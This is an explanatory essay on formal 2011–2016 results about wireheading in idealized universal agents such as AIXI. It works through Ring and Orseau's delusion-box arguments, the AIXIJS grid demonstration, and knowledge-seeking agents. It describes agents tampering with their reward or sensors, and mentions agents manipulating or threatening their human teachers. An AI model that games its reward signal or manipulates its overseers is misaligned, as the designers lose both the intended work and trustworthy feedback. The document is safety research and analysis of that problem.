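# Formal results on wireheading in universal agents before deep learning

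## What is a universal agent, and what is wireheading?

An agent wireheads when it raises its own reward signal directly instead of doing what the signal is meant to measure. The standard example is a rat pressing a bar that sends current into its own brain. In 2011 and 2012, Laurent Orseau, Mark Ring, Daniel Dewey and Bill Hibbard wrote several short papers on whether an artificial agent would do the same. They studied universal agents, the most capable agents anyone knew how to specify. A universal agent is an idealized agent with unlimited computing time that weighs every computable environment it might be in and picks the action with the highest expected utility.

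Nobody can build a universal agent, but the concept is useful because a lack of intelligence can't explain the agent's behavior. If a universal agent wireheads, the problem is what it is maximizing. The papers came out just before deep learning came to dominate the field, and they describe agents as equations rather than trained networks.

### The agent and its environment

The best-known universal agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter developed while at the Swiss AI institute IDSIA. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007) models the agent and its environment as two machines that take turns. In each cycle the agent writes an action on a tape. The environment reads the action and writes back a perception, which the agent reads before it acts again. Each machine also has a private work tape that the other cannot reach. This builds in a large assumption, usually called dualism, that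 the agent thinks outside the world, where nothing in the world can alter its thinking.

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) starts from a slightly more general version of this setup. The history $h = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t, a_t)$ is the record of all observations and actions so far, and $|h|$ is its length. An environment is a program $q$ that takes actions as input and outputs observations. A program is consistent with $h$ if, given the actions in $h$, it outputs exactly the observations in $h$. Given the sets of possible actions and observations, a prior, a horizon function and a utility function define an agent.

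The prior, $\rho$, is the weight that the agent gives each possible environment before it has any experience. For AIXI the weight of a program is 2 to the minus its length in bits, so each extra bit halves it. This is a formal version of Occam's razor, and Hutter took it from Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction. The total weight left after a history $h$ is a sum over the set $Q_h$ of programs still consistent with it:

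$$\xi(h) = \sum_{q \in Q_h} 2^{-|q|}$$

Such an agent learns only by dropping a program from the sum when an observation contradicts it, which gives the remaining programs a larger share of the total weight.

The sum runs over infinitely many programs, and no algorithm can compute it exactly. Hutter also defined a limited agent that considers only programs up to length $l$ and running time $t$, but its computation time still grows as $t \cdot 2^l$. The prior also depends on the language in which programs are written, because the language determines their length. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an unlucky or adversarial choice of language can make AIXI misbehave drastically.

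The horizon function, $w(t,k)$, is the weight that an agent deciding at step $t$ gives to utility at a future step $k$. Ring and Orseau's reward learner gives weight 1 to every step up to a fixed distance $m$ ahead and 0 to later steps. Their goal-seeking agent uses $2^{t-k}$, so each step of delay halves the weight given to reaching the goal.

The utility function, $u$, assigns a score to a history. Three lines then determine everything the agent does:

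$$a_t = \arg\max_{a}\; v_t(ha)$$

$$v_t(ha) = \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid ha)\, v_t(hao)$$

$$v_t(h) = w(t,|h|)\,u(h) + \max_{a}\, v_t(ha)$$

In the first line, the agent takes the action with the highest value given its history. The second line defines an action's value as a weighted average over the possible next observations. The weight $\rho(o \mid ha)$ is the share of the surviving programs, by prior weight, that would output $o$ next. The third line defines a history's value as its current utility, scaled by the horizon function, plus the value of the best next action. The second and third lines are defined in terms of each other, so the agent in effect plans through every possible future within its horizon, assuming that it will choose the best action at each step.

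### An example with two levers

Suppose an agent can pull a left lever or a right lever, its only observation is a reward between 0 and 1, and only two programs could be its environment. Under both programs, the left lever always gives a reward of 0.5. Under program A, which is 3 bits long, the right lever always gives 0. Under program B, which is 4 bits long, it always gives 1. AIXI's prior gives A a weight of 1/8 and B a weight of 1/16, so the agent starts out assigning a probability of 2/3 to A and 1/3 to B.

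An agent that counts only the next reward pulls left, because left gives 0.5 for certain and right gives 1/3 on average. Left gives the same reward under both programs, so the agent learns nothing from pulling it and will keep pulling it forever.

Now let the next three rewards count equally ($m = 2$).

- Left first: the agent gets 0.5 and still holds A twice as likely as B. The best it can expect from the two remaining pulls is 1, so the total is 1.5.
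- Right first: with probability 2/3 it gets 0, knows that it is in A, and pulls left twice for a total of 1. With probability 1/3 it gets 1, knows that it is in B, and pulls right twice more for a total of 3. The average is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 3, or about 1.67.

So the agent pulls right. Suppose the reward is 1. Program A would have output 0, so A drops out, B holds all the remaining weight, and the agent pulls right from then on. The agent tried the unknown lever because its horizon was long enough to make the information worthwhile, even though the formula has no term for curiosity or exploration.

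### Reward and utility

In the lever example the agent's score was the number that came in, and AIXI works the same way. Hutter splits each perception into an ordinary observation and a reward, and the agent maximizes the sum of future rewards. He gave a practical reason for this design, which was that humans would eventually be the agent's environment and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". The purpose is therefore defined outside the agent, which is only instructed to make a number large.

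Ring and Orseau moved the scoring into the agent, whose definition includes a function $u$ of the whole history. The reward learner is the special case $u(h) = r_{|h|}$, which returns only the latest reward. The goal-seeking agent scores 1 at the step where its observations meet the goal, which can happen only once, and 0 at every other step. The prediction-seeking agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next input. Apart from $u$ and the horizon function, all of these agents share the same three-line definition.

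Suppose the right lever is attached to a water valve and the reward is the reading on a flow gauge. The designer wants water. In one possible environment, the lever opens the valve, water flows and the gauge shows 1. In another, the lever jams the gauge at 1 and the pipe stays dry. A reward learner values the two environments equally, because $u$ copies the gauge reading, which is 1 in both. It would also knowingly pull a lever that jams the gauge if doing so gave more reward than opening the valve.

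A utility function over histories can penalize some tampering, because the history includes the agent's own actions. A designer could write a $u$ that gives 0 to any history in which the agent has tampered with the gauge, though specifying every form of tampering would be hard. But no function of the history can distinguish two environments that have produced identical histories. And a $u$ that depends only on observations, as the goal seeker's does, leaves the agent open to much the same trick as the reward learner, because the right observations get the same utility wherever they come from. So an agent with a utility function and no reward signal can still be maximizing something that faked inputs can increase.

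### Where the worry came from

In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner reported an experiment in which a rat pushed a bar that sent current through a wire into the reward center of its brain, as described in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013). The word "wireheading" came by way of science fiction. According to WordDisk's *Wirehead (science fiction)*, a "wirehead" in Larry Niven's Known Space stories is a person with an implant that stimulates the brain's pleasure centers, and wireheads usually die from neglecting their basic needs. One such death is central to a 1969 Niven story.

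Hibbard pointed out that the comparison with the rat is exact only for reward learners. An agent with some other utility function has no reward signal to stimulate, so the term "wireheading" has to be extended to cover it. Hibbard thought it was natural to extend the term to the use of Ring and Orseau's delusion box, which lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them.

The argument that AIXI in particular would go wrong this way is older than any of the formal papers. On April 24, 2002, Hutter posted a link to the theory on a mailing list. Wei Dai, a computer engineer best known for work in cryptography, replied the next day. In *Re: decision theory papers*, Dai (2002) observed that Hutter's model encodes the agent's real goals in the environment, which must evaluate the agent's actions. Unless the evaluating part is as intelligent as the agent, the agent will find its weak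 points and collect rewards "without actually acomplishing [sic] any real objectives". Dai gave drug abuse as an example. Assuming that the environment is intelligent enough only moves the problem elsewhere.

Dai also sketched a remedy, which was to put the evaluation inside the agent and give it objectives about the internal state of the environment, not only about the information that reaches it. Otherwise, Dai argued, the model cannot explain why people care about things they will never see, such as what happens after they die. Dai expected the remedy to be very difficult, because there was little theory about the internal states of arbitrary programs. Hibbard's 2012 proposal took up essentially the same idea.

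Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, was harsher. In *Re: Structure of AI*, Yudkowsky (2004) named two separate faults in AIXI. One was that the agent is sealed off, so AIXI cannot model what hitting itself over the head with a hammer would do to its own thinking. The other was "a reward channel riveted to the input channel", which Yudkowsky considered just as broken for building a friendly AI. The message states both faults briefly and does not derive them. A wiki entry at LessWrong (2013), a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, traces the fuller argument to a January 2005 post on another mailing list, SL4. There Yudkowsky argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do.

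Hutter was less alarmed in his 2005 book on AIXI, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. He granted that a sufficiently intelligent agent might raise its rewards by manipulating or threatening its human teachers. He also granted that, where there are no humans to manipulate and the rewards serve the agent's survival, AIXI might hack into its reward feedback directly. But he thought AIXI would probably resist, since the hack would be unlikely to help it survive in the long run, and compared it to people who avoid hard drugs because of the consequences. Under the value formula, however, survival matters to AIXI only because of the rewards that come later. If AIXI could hold the signal at its maximum until its horizon ends, no course of action without the hack could score higher. The comparison with drugs therefore works only where the hack causes rewards to fall before the horizon ends.

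The computer scientist Steve Omohundro expected advanced systems to avoid wireheading. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that a rational system would guard against counterfeit utility, as it would guard its goals against change. This conflicts less with Dai and Yudkowsky than it seems to, because Omohundro had in mind a system whose utility function is about the world. Such a system loses by deceiving itself, whereas AIXI's utility is a copy of an input, so AIXI has nothing to be deceived about. In a 2013 survey that credits Omohundro with the comparisons to drugs and counterfeiting, Yampolskiy still considered wireheading unsolved for rational self-improving machines above a certain capacity, although many people believed that such machines would choose not to do it.

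### The 2011 conference

These arguments had circulated mostly on mailing lists before they appeared in a refereed volume in August 2011, at the fourth Conference on Artificial General Intelligence in Mountain View, California. According to AGI-11's *Announcement* (2011), most AI researchers had for decades worked on "narrow AI", systems for specific and highly constrained tasks, and the conference was for those who wanted to return to the original goal of building thinking machines. The proceedings, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2011), edited by Jürgen Schmidhuber, Kristinn Thórisson and Moshe Looks, contain 28 full papers and 26 short ones out of 103 submissions.

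Two papers by Orseau and Ring open the AGI 2011 proceedings (dblp, *AGI 2011*, 2011). *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* concerns agents that can rewrite their own code. The second paper, on delusion and survival, also lets agents falsify their inputs, and then lets the environment rewrite the agent. Dewey's *Learning What to Value*, in the same volume, argues that reward is the wrong thing to maximize and proposes agents that learn a utility function instead. Orseau and Ring won the Solomonoff AGI Theory Prize at the 2011 conference and the Kurzweil Award for Best Idea at the 2012 conference, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*.

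Ring and Orseau presented their observations as "statements" and "arguments" rather than as theorems and proofs, though they gave proofs where they could. The arguments depend on assumptions, including that the agent has already explored enough to give the delusion box as high a probability as the argument needs. Ring and Orseau also pair each learning agent with an ideal variant that already knows the true environment. Some of the statements, including the one about knowledge-seeking agents, strictly speaking apply only to the variant. They expect the learning agent to end up behaving like its ideal variant, by analogy with AIXI, but do not prove it.

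## Why does a reward maximizer use a delusion box?

The agent at the water valve would jam its gauge if that gave it more reward than pumping water. Ring and Orseau asked what happens when an agent can tamper with all of its inputs in this way. They started from a familiar robotics problem. A designer rewards a robot for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, hoping it will explore, but the robot soon finds that turning in circles earns the most reward. An agent in the real world will probably control much of its immediate surroundings, including whatever reaches its sensors, so they thought an intelligent agent would probably find a shortcut there too. They modeled that shortcut as a delusion box.

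### How the box works

Ring and Orseau split the environment in two. The inner environment is the world proper, and the delusion box stands between it and the agent, so that everything the agent observes passes through the box. The agent's action also has two parts, an ordinary action $a^e_t$, such as pulling a lever, and a program $d_t$ for the box to run:

$$a_t = \langle d_t, a^e_t \rangle \qquad\qquad o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

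At each step the inner environment reads $a^e_t$ and outputs $o^e_t$. The box runs $d_t$ on that output, and the agent receives the result, $o_t$. The inner environment cannot read $d_t$. The box initially runs the identity function, which leaves the output unchanged.

Suppose the inner environment outputs a camera picture of a dry pipe and a reward of 0. If $d_t$ is the program "set the reward to 1 and leave the rest alone", the agent receives the same picture and a reward of 1.

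Adding a delusion box doesn't change the agent. An environment with a box is still a computable program, so AIXI's prior already gives it some weight. The agent doesn't know in advance that its actions have two parts, and has to learn this from its observations.

### Three agents

Three of Ring and Orseau's four agents use the box. The fourth, the knowledge seeker, has no lasting reason to. The reinforcement-learning agent, the reward learner in the water-valve example, scores each step by its latest reward, a number between 0 and 1, and gives equal weight to every step up to $m$ ahead. The goal seeker scores 1 once, when its observations meet the goal, and each step of delay halves the value of that score. The prediction seeker scores 1 for every correct prediction and has the same horizon as the reinforcement-learning agent.

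The prediction seeker predicts whichever observation has the most prior weight, given the history. Ring and Orseau score the agent on its "next input", which the history does not yet contain. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, avoided this problem by scoring the latest observation against the prediction the agent would have made just before it arrived.

### The reward maximizer's choice

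Ring and Orseau's first statement is that the reinforcement-learning agent will use the box. To argue for it, they compare the reward the agent expects if it uses the box with the reward it expects if it doesn't. Let $p = P(DB)$ be the probability the agent assigns to having a delusion box, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward per step it expects if a box exists and it doesn't use it.

An agent that uses the box gets a reward of 1 at every step if the box exists. If there is no box, it gets at least 0. So its expected reward per step is at least $p$:

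$$v_{\text{yes}} \;\ge\; p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot 0 \;=\; p$$

An agent that doesn't use the box gets $\bar r$ if the box exists, and at most 1 if it doesn't:

$$v_{\text{no}} \;\le\; p\,\bar r + (1-p)$$

The agent must prefer the box once the least it can expect with the box exceeds the most it can expect without it:

$$p > p\,\bar r + 1 - p \;\iff\; p\,(2 - \bar r) > 1 \;\iff\; p > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

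If honest work earns 0.5 per step, the agent will use the box by the time it is more than 2/3 sure that the box exists. The threshold is about 91% if honest work earns 0.9, and 50% if the agent expects nothing from honest work. An agent that already expects a reward of 1 at every step would need a probability above 1, so the argument gives it no reason to use the box.

The value formula adds up rewards over $m + 1$ steps, so values can be much larger than 1, and the bounds make sense only as averages per step. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) explicitly called $\bar r$ an "expected average reward". He also wrote the bounds with $\ge$ and $\le$, as above, where Ring and Orseau used strict inequalities. The weaker form is safer because it allows a useless program to earn exactly 0, and it gives the same threshold.

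The two versions differ more in how they end. Hibbard said that the agent can push $P(DB)$ arbitrarily close to 1 by exploring, at which point the box is the better choice for any $\bar r$ below 1, but he gave no threshold. Ring and Orseau's version is more informative because it gives a threshold for how sure the agent has to be, and it treats exploration as a separate assumption.

Hibbard also remarked that these arguments are not complete proofs, though they are written formally. For the reward maximizer, the inequality is a proof once $p$ is above the threshold. This covers the ideal variant that knows the true environment, because that agent has $p = 1$ and the condition reduces to $\bar r < 1$. The gap is the informal claim that an agent which has to learn about the box will become sure enough for $p$ to pass the threshold.

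### How sure does the agent need to be?

The threshold is sufficient but not necessary. To favor honest work as much as possible, Ring and Orseau assumed that it earns the maximum reward of 1 in every world without a box, and that trying to use a box that isn't there earns nothing. Milder assumptions lower the threshold.

Suppose first that honest work earns $\bar r$ whether or not there is a box. The agent then uses the box when $p > \bar r$.

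Next, suppose that trying to use a missing box costs only a little. The action still carries an ordinary part, after all, and an environment without a box might simply ignore the rest. If the attempt costs $c$ per step compared with honest work, the agent uses the box when

$$p\,(1 - \bar r) > (1-p)\,c \quad\iff\quad p > \frac{c}{c + 1 - \bar r}$$

When $c$ is 0, any probability above 0 is enough.

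In both cases, the agent keeps sending programs to a missing box forever, which is strange for a learner. Suppose instead that one trial shows the agent whether the box exists, that a failed trial loses the whole reward for that step, and that the agent weighs 100 steps equally. The agent then loses $\bar r$ once if the trial fails and gains $1 - \bar r$ on each of the 100 steps if it succeeds.

| Honest reward per step | Ring and Orseau's threshold | Honest work pays the same with or without a box | Failed use costs 0.1 per step | One trial, 100 steps |
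|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.08 |

So an agent with a long horizon may find the box worth trying when it thinks there is a 1% chance that the box exists. The agent with two levers tried the unknown one for the same reason.

The agent could also leave the box alone now and use it later, which the bounds don't cover. If honest work gives the same reward at every step, waiting doesn't help. Each step of delay loses $1 - \bar r$ in reward if there is a box, and if there isn't, the reward lost in a failed trial doesn't depend on when it happens.

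Once the box supplies the reward, the ordinary part of the action no longer affects the agent's score, because the inner environment in this setup cannot affect the box or the agent. All ordinary actions therefore have the same value. Ring and Orseau's agent breaks ties alphabetically, so from then on it takes the first ordinary action in the list, whether or not that action serves the designer's goal.

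Ring and Orseau point out that a Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite increases its expected utility, would also use the box. The proof requirement prevents mistakes about utility, but using the box is not such a mistake when the utility is the reward received.

### The goal seeker's shortcut

The second statement is that the goal-seeking agent will use the box too. Its goal is a test on its observations, and the box can produce any observations. Let $L$ be the length of the shortest string of observations that would meet the goal from here, and $l$ the number of real actions it would take to bring the goal about. Each step of delay halves the value of success, so the comparison is

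$$v_{\text{yes}} \ge p \cdot 2^{-L} \qquad\qquad v_{\text{no}} \le 2^{-l}$$

and the agent uses the box when $p > 2^{L - l}$.

Suppose the agent's goal is to see three particular camera frames in a row, which show the view from a hilltop, and that the walk up takes 13 actions. Faking the frames with the delusion box takes 3 actions and is worth 1/8 if the box works, while walking is worth 1/8192. The agent therefore prefers the box if it thinks the chance that the box works is above 1/1024. If the walk took 4 actions, the threshold would be 1/2, and if it took 3, the agent would gain nothing by faking.

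The goal seeker's threshold for using the box is far lower than the reward maximizer's, 1/1024 against 2/3, mostly because the two cases use different assumptions. Ring and Orseau assume that the goal seeker's honest route takes 13 actions whether or not there is a box, but they allow the reward maximizer's honest work to be perfect wherever there is no box. If the goal seeker might also do better without a box, reaching the goal honestly in 3 steps, its threshold would be $1/(2 - 1/1024)$, just over 1/2. If honest work instead gets the same score everywhere, the threshold for both agents is the honest score divided by the faked one. That is 0.5 or 0.9 for the reward maximizers in the table and 1/1024 for the goal seeker.

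The two agents differ more afterwards. The reward maximizer has a reason to keep the box running at every step. The goal seeker can reach its goal only once, so after the third faked frame no action has any value to it, including further use of the box. Ring and Orseau say that only the knowledge seeker will avoid constant use of the box, but the formula supports only brief use by the goal seeker.

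### The prediction seeker's quiet life

The argument for the third statement, that the prediction seeker will use the box, relies on a limit on the agent's prediction errors. When the agent predicts wrongly, the observation that arrives had no more weight behind it than the predicted one, so it had at most half of the total. Every program that predicted anything else drops out, so each error removes at least half of the surviving weight. The true environment $q$ never drops out and keeps its original weight, $\rho(q)$, so the agent can make at most $-\log_2 \rho(q)$ errors in total. With AIXI's prior, that means at most 100 errors in a world whose program is 100 bits long.

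The bound on errors is a theorem, for which Ring and Orseau cite Hutter's *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007). Hutter proved a closely related bound for predicting a fixed sequence. The probabilities that the predictor gives to wrong continuations sum over all time to at most $\ln(1/w)$, where $w$ is the true sequence's prior weight. For $w = 2^{-100}$, this bound is about 69.

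The argument from there to the box is informal. Many environments contain a delusion box, and together they have more prior weight than the one true environment, so the agent should need fewer errors to become convinced that it has a box than to learn exactly which environment lies behind it. Suppose the environments with a box have a combined weight of $2^{-10}$, and the true one has $2^{-100}$. Then the agent might learn about the box after about 10 errors, and make as many as 90 more before it identifies the true environment.

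Once the environments with a box hold more than half of the surviving weight, the agent can program the box to output only zeros. More than half of the weight is then on a zero, so the agent predicts a zero. If the box is real, the agent makes no more errors, even though the world behind the box is unpredictable.

Ring and Orseau give no bounds on value here, though they did for the other two agents, and the argument has two weaknesses. The estimate of 10 errors treats all the environments with a box as a single hypothesis, but observations will rule out some of them and so lower their combined weight. The benefit of the box is also limited, because in a deterministic, computable world the agent has only a finite number of errors left to make, at most 90 in the example. After making them, it predicts the real world as well as it would predict zeros. The incentive to use the box is therefore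 strongest early on, when the agent knows little except that it has a box. A reward maximizer, by contrast, gains $1 - \bar r$ from the box at every step as long as the reward it would get without the box is below 1.

### What the agent has to have learned already

All three arguments assume that the agent already believes in the box strongly enough, as Ring and Orseau say in a footnote. They therefore show only what an agent with that belief would do.

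Evidence for a box would build up quickly if the agent looked for it. Suppose the agent starts by giving a box a probability of 1 in 1,000, then tests for one by sending programs that write binary digits of its choosing into its input. Suppose also that the rival models of the environment, which have no box, give each digit a probability of one half. After 10 digits match its choices, the odds in favor of a box are 1,024 times higher, and the agent thinks a box slightly more likely than not. After 20, it is more than 99.9% sure.

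But the agent has to run the test. The short-sighted agent with two levers never tried the right one, and it learned nothing from pulling the left one forever. The argument for the first statement does not settle whether an ideal agent explores enough to find a box.

Ring and Orseau also assume that the box is safe to use. The inner environment has no access to the program and can't penalize the agent for using it, and the agent can't die, so it has "nothing to lose".

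### Which of the agents is deluded?

The name "delusion box" is misleading in the reward maximizer's case, because that agent has no false beliefs. It uses the box to replace only the reward and leaves the rest of the observation unchanged, so it can still see the dry pipe. Its history includes its own actions, and its model of the world includes the box. It correctly predicts that using the box will give it a reward of 1.

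*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives a later formal version of this, in which the delusion changes only the reward. The environment's state determines an inner reward, which is the reward the evaluator intended to give. The state also includes a function that turns the inner reward into the reward the agent observes. In the paper's example, a chess player gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If it makes its sensor always report 1, the function returns 1 whatever happens on the board. A reinforcement-learning agent wireheads when it predicts that such a state will give it full reward.

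The goal seeker and the prediction seeker lose more of their real observations. The goal seeker generally has to replace its observations because its goal is a test on them, though if the goal concerned only part of the observation, it could leave the rest alone. The prediction seeker has to replace everything, because any part of the world it lets through could cause a prediction error. Ring and Orseau describe both agents as blinding themselves, but neither has to be fooled. The hill walker no longer sees where it is, but its history records the programs it sent to the box, so it has every reason to think the view is fake.

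Ring and Orseau said that the reward maximizer's behavior invites comparison with drug use, but that this agent, unlike a human drug user, keeps its ability to reason and its information about the world. They thought the two self-blinding agents were closer to the human case.

Later summaries dropped these distinctions. LessWrong's wiki entry on the *delusion box* describes an agent that sabotages its own source of information. Its example is the reinforcement-learning agent, the only one of the three that doesn't need to do this. In *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014) wrote that Ring and Orseau "showed" that some artificial agents "will behave like drug addicts". This presents a conditional argument as a result and omits the caveat about what the reward maximizer keeps.

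In Ring and Orseau's view, all three agents care about "some inner value" and not about the environment itself. Hibbard put this more formally, saying that the results are about agents whose utility functions depend only on observations. That is accurate for the reward maximizer and the goal seeker, but the prediction seeker's score also depends on its prior and its past actions, because those determine what it predicts. The prediction seeker still uses the delusion box, so adding actions to the utility function isn't enough by itself to keep an agent away from the box.

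### A demonstration on a grid

Several years later, a small program demonstrated the reward maximizer's choice. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a master's thesis at the Australian National University, presented a set of universal agents scaled down to run in a web browser. The agents move around a grid maze and look for a tile that dispenses rewards. In the standard version, described in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017), an agent loses 1 point for walking over an empty tile and 10 for bumping into a wall, and on the dispenser it gets 100 points with a probability of 0.75. Without using a delusion box, the best it can do is stay on the dispenser and collect an average of 75 points per step.

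For the wireheading demonstration, Aslanides added a tile that lets the agent modify its own sensors. After the agent visits it, every reward it receives is the largest whole number that JavaScript handles safely, about $10^{16}$. The agent, a scaled-down version of AIXI, at first explores the maze as usual, looking for the dispenser. When the tile comes within six steps, which is as far ahead as the agent plans, it stops searching and heads straight for the tile. Afterwards it gets the maximum reward whatever it does, so it has no incentive to do anything useful.

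This example illustrates the argument but adds no evidence for it. The thesis shows only a single run, in two pictures, and the 2017 paper's experiments do not include it. The reward values also made any other outcome impossible. By the ratio of honest to faked reward, a probability of less than 1 in 100 trillion would be enough to make the tile worth visiting.

The agent turned toward the tile before it had ever stood on it, so its model must have contained the tile's effect from the start. In one of the two kinds of model that Aslanides and colleagues describe, the agent knows the maze's layout and how everything in it works, and is uncertain only about where the dispenser is. So the programmer supplied the knowledge that Ring and Orseau assume the agent has picked up by exploring. The demonstration does clearly show the effect of the horizon. The tile's enormous reward had no influence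 on the agent while the tile was more than six steps away.

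## Why does a knowledge-seeking agent avoid the delusion box?

The fourth agent in Ring and Orseau's comparison gets its utility from learning. It chooses actions by the same three lines as the reward maximizer, with a different utility function and horizon function:

$$u(h) = -\rho(h) \qquad\qquad w(t,k) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } k - t = m\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Since $\rho(h)$ is the weight of the programs still consistent with the history, lowering it means ruling out possible environments. The true program $q$ always remains consistent, so the utility can't rise above $-\rho(q)$.

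The horizon function counts utility only at $m$ steps ahead. Utility at that step reflects everything the agent has learned by then, because $\rho(h)$ never increases as $h$ grows.

### Four candidate worlds

Suppose the agent has two levers, and four programs could be its environment, each with a weight of 1/4. All four contain a delusion box, which the agent can use to replace a lever's output with a 0.

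| Action | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull left, leave the box alone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pull right, leave the box alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pull either, have the box write 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Let $m = 0$, so that only the next observation counts. If the agent pulls the left lever and leaves the observation unaltered, a 0 rules out C and D, and a 1 rules out A and B. Either way $\rho(h)$ falls from 1 to 1/2, and the utility is −1/2. If the agent has the box write a 0, it sees a 0, as all four programs predicted, so no program is ruled out and the utility stays at −1. The agent therefore pulls a lever without altering the observation, and on the next step it does the same with the other lever, which leaves a single program and a utility of −1/4. After that it has nothing left to learn, and every action has the same value.

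The same reasoning works for any program the agent could send, as long as all the remaining candidates contain the same box. The box computes what the agent sees from the inner environment's output, so two candidates with the same inner output look the same to the agent, whatever program it sends. If their inner outputs differ, the program can keep or erase the difference. Therefore, no program can rule out a candidate that the unaltered observation would have left in.

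For an agent that isn't sure it has a box, however, using the box is an experiment. Suppose it puts half its weight on programs without a box and knows that the left lever outputs 0. If it pulls the lever and tells the box to flip the digit, a 1 rules out every program without a box, and a 0 rules out every program with one.

### What statement 4 covers

Ring and Orseau's fourth statement is that the optimal knowledge-seeking agent "will not consistently use the delusion box". Their argument reverses the one about the prediction seeker. The programs the agent sends to the box cannot push $\rho(h)$ below the combined weight of all environments with a box. That combined weight exceeds the weight of the one true environment, so the agent can lower $\rho(h)$ further by studying the world behind the box, which it can't do while the box overwrites its observations.

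The statement is about the ideal variant, which already knows the true environment. This agent can still seek knowledge because it uses the true environment to predict the results of its actions but scores histories by $\rho$. It is like a teacher who knows the answer and picks the experiments that would convince a student fastest.

The word "consistently" leaves room for occasional use, such as the flipping test, but the statement still needs two qualifications that the paper does not give. The first is that the statement is plausible only if using the box means overwriting what the inner environment outputs. A program that flips every digit loses no information, so the agent has no reason to prefer the unaltered observation to the flipped one and might flip digits forever.

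The other qualification is that the agent can put off its last experiment forever, because its horizon moves forward at each step. Suppose that in the example with four worlds, the agent has made its first honest pull and $m = 1$, so that the date is two observations away. The agent needs only one more pull. It can pull now, or use the box now and pull next time, and both plans end at −1/4. If using the box comes first in the alphabetical order that breaks ties, the agent uses it, and on the next step the date has moved on and the agent faces the same tie. Counting utility at every step up to the date would remove this tie, because early learning would then keep $\rho(h)$ low for longer.

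Orseau developed the agent further in his own paper that year, *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, which presents it as needing no teacher, whereas AIXI needs someone to supply its rewards. The paper proves strong asymptotic optimality for a class of horizon functions, meaning that the learning agent's value converges to that of the best it could do from its current position if it knew the environment. This result supplies much of the link between the learner and its ideal variant, which the delusion-box paper stated only as an expectation. The proof doesn't by itself stop an agent from continually postponing, because the postponing agent's value is already as high as any.

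### Can knowledge be faked?

Orseau gave the intuition behind statement 4 in a September 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). An agent can easily fake rewards, but it cannot fake knowledge, because it already knows whatever it would put into its own input. Orseau also conjectured, though he was "not 100% sure", that knowledge seeking may be the only non-trivial utility function with this property.

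A knowledge-seeking agent avoids the delusion box because its utility increases when the input was hard to predict, and a universal agent can always predict what its own program will write. The utility function depends only on the history and the prior, not on the world behind the observations. The prediction seeker's score also depends only on the history and the prior, but it doesn't increase when the input was hard to predict.

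That last step needs unlimited computing time. An agent running on a real computer could give the box a program whose output the agent has no time to work out, such as one that generates a long pseudorandom sequence of digits. Each digit would be new information to the agent but would teach it nothing about the world outside the box. The claim that knowledge cannot be faked is therefore weaker for agents that can be built.

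The conjecture also has to cover a family of utility functions, because Ring and Orseau say that a surprise-seeking agent, which scores 1 whenever its input differs from its prediction, can't use the box to maximize its utility either. The two kinds of agent are similar enough that *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a paper on utility functions for AIXI, describes the early knowledge seekers as having an "intrinsic desire for surprise".

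### Static on a television

Surprise and knowledge are equivalent only in deterministic environments, and Orseau told MIRI that the 2011 agent works only in those. In stochastic environments, it may mistake noise for information and "stare at a detuned TV screen forever", which Orseau thought one could well call self-delusion.

When the world involves chance, each candidate environment gives probabilities for the next observation. The agent averages these, weighted by how much it believes each candidate, to get its own probability. Aslanides and colleagues point out that this average mixes the agent's uncertainty about which candidate is true with the noise within each candidate. More of either lowers $\rho(h)$.

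Suppose a screen shows eight random binary digits at each step, and every candidate correctly treats them as random. Each pattern has probability 1/256 under every candidate, so whatever appears lowers $\rho(h)$ by a factor of 256 without changing the candidates' relative weights. Pulling a lever whose result rules out half the candidates by weight lowers $\rho(h)$ only by a factor of 2, so the agent watches the screen instead.

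Taking logarithms doesn't help. Aslanides and colleagues credit Orseau with a second version of the agent, whose utility is $-\log \rho(h)$, and the two versions can disagree about which experiment is better. If one test splits the weight in half and another splits it into shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the original agent prefers the even split, which leaves 0.50 of the weight on average, compared with 0.52 for the uneven one. The logarithmic agent prefers the uneven split, from which it expects 1.36 bits, compared with 1 bit from the even one. But it gets 8 bits from eight binary digits of static, so it watches the screen too.

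### Counting only what changes beliefs

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, replaced the utility function. Their agent, KL-KSA, maximizes expected information gain. The "KL" stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Looking one step ahead, the value of an action is

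$$\sum_{\nu} w_\nu \sum_{o} \nu(o)\,\log_2 \frac{\nu(o)}{\rho(o)}$$

where $w_\nu$ is the agent's current belief in candidate $\nu$, $\nu(o)$ is the probability that this candidate gives to observation $o$, and $\rho(o)$ is the agent's own averaged probability. If all the candidates give an observation the same probability, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The observation then counts for nothing, however unlikely it was.

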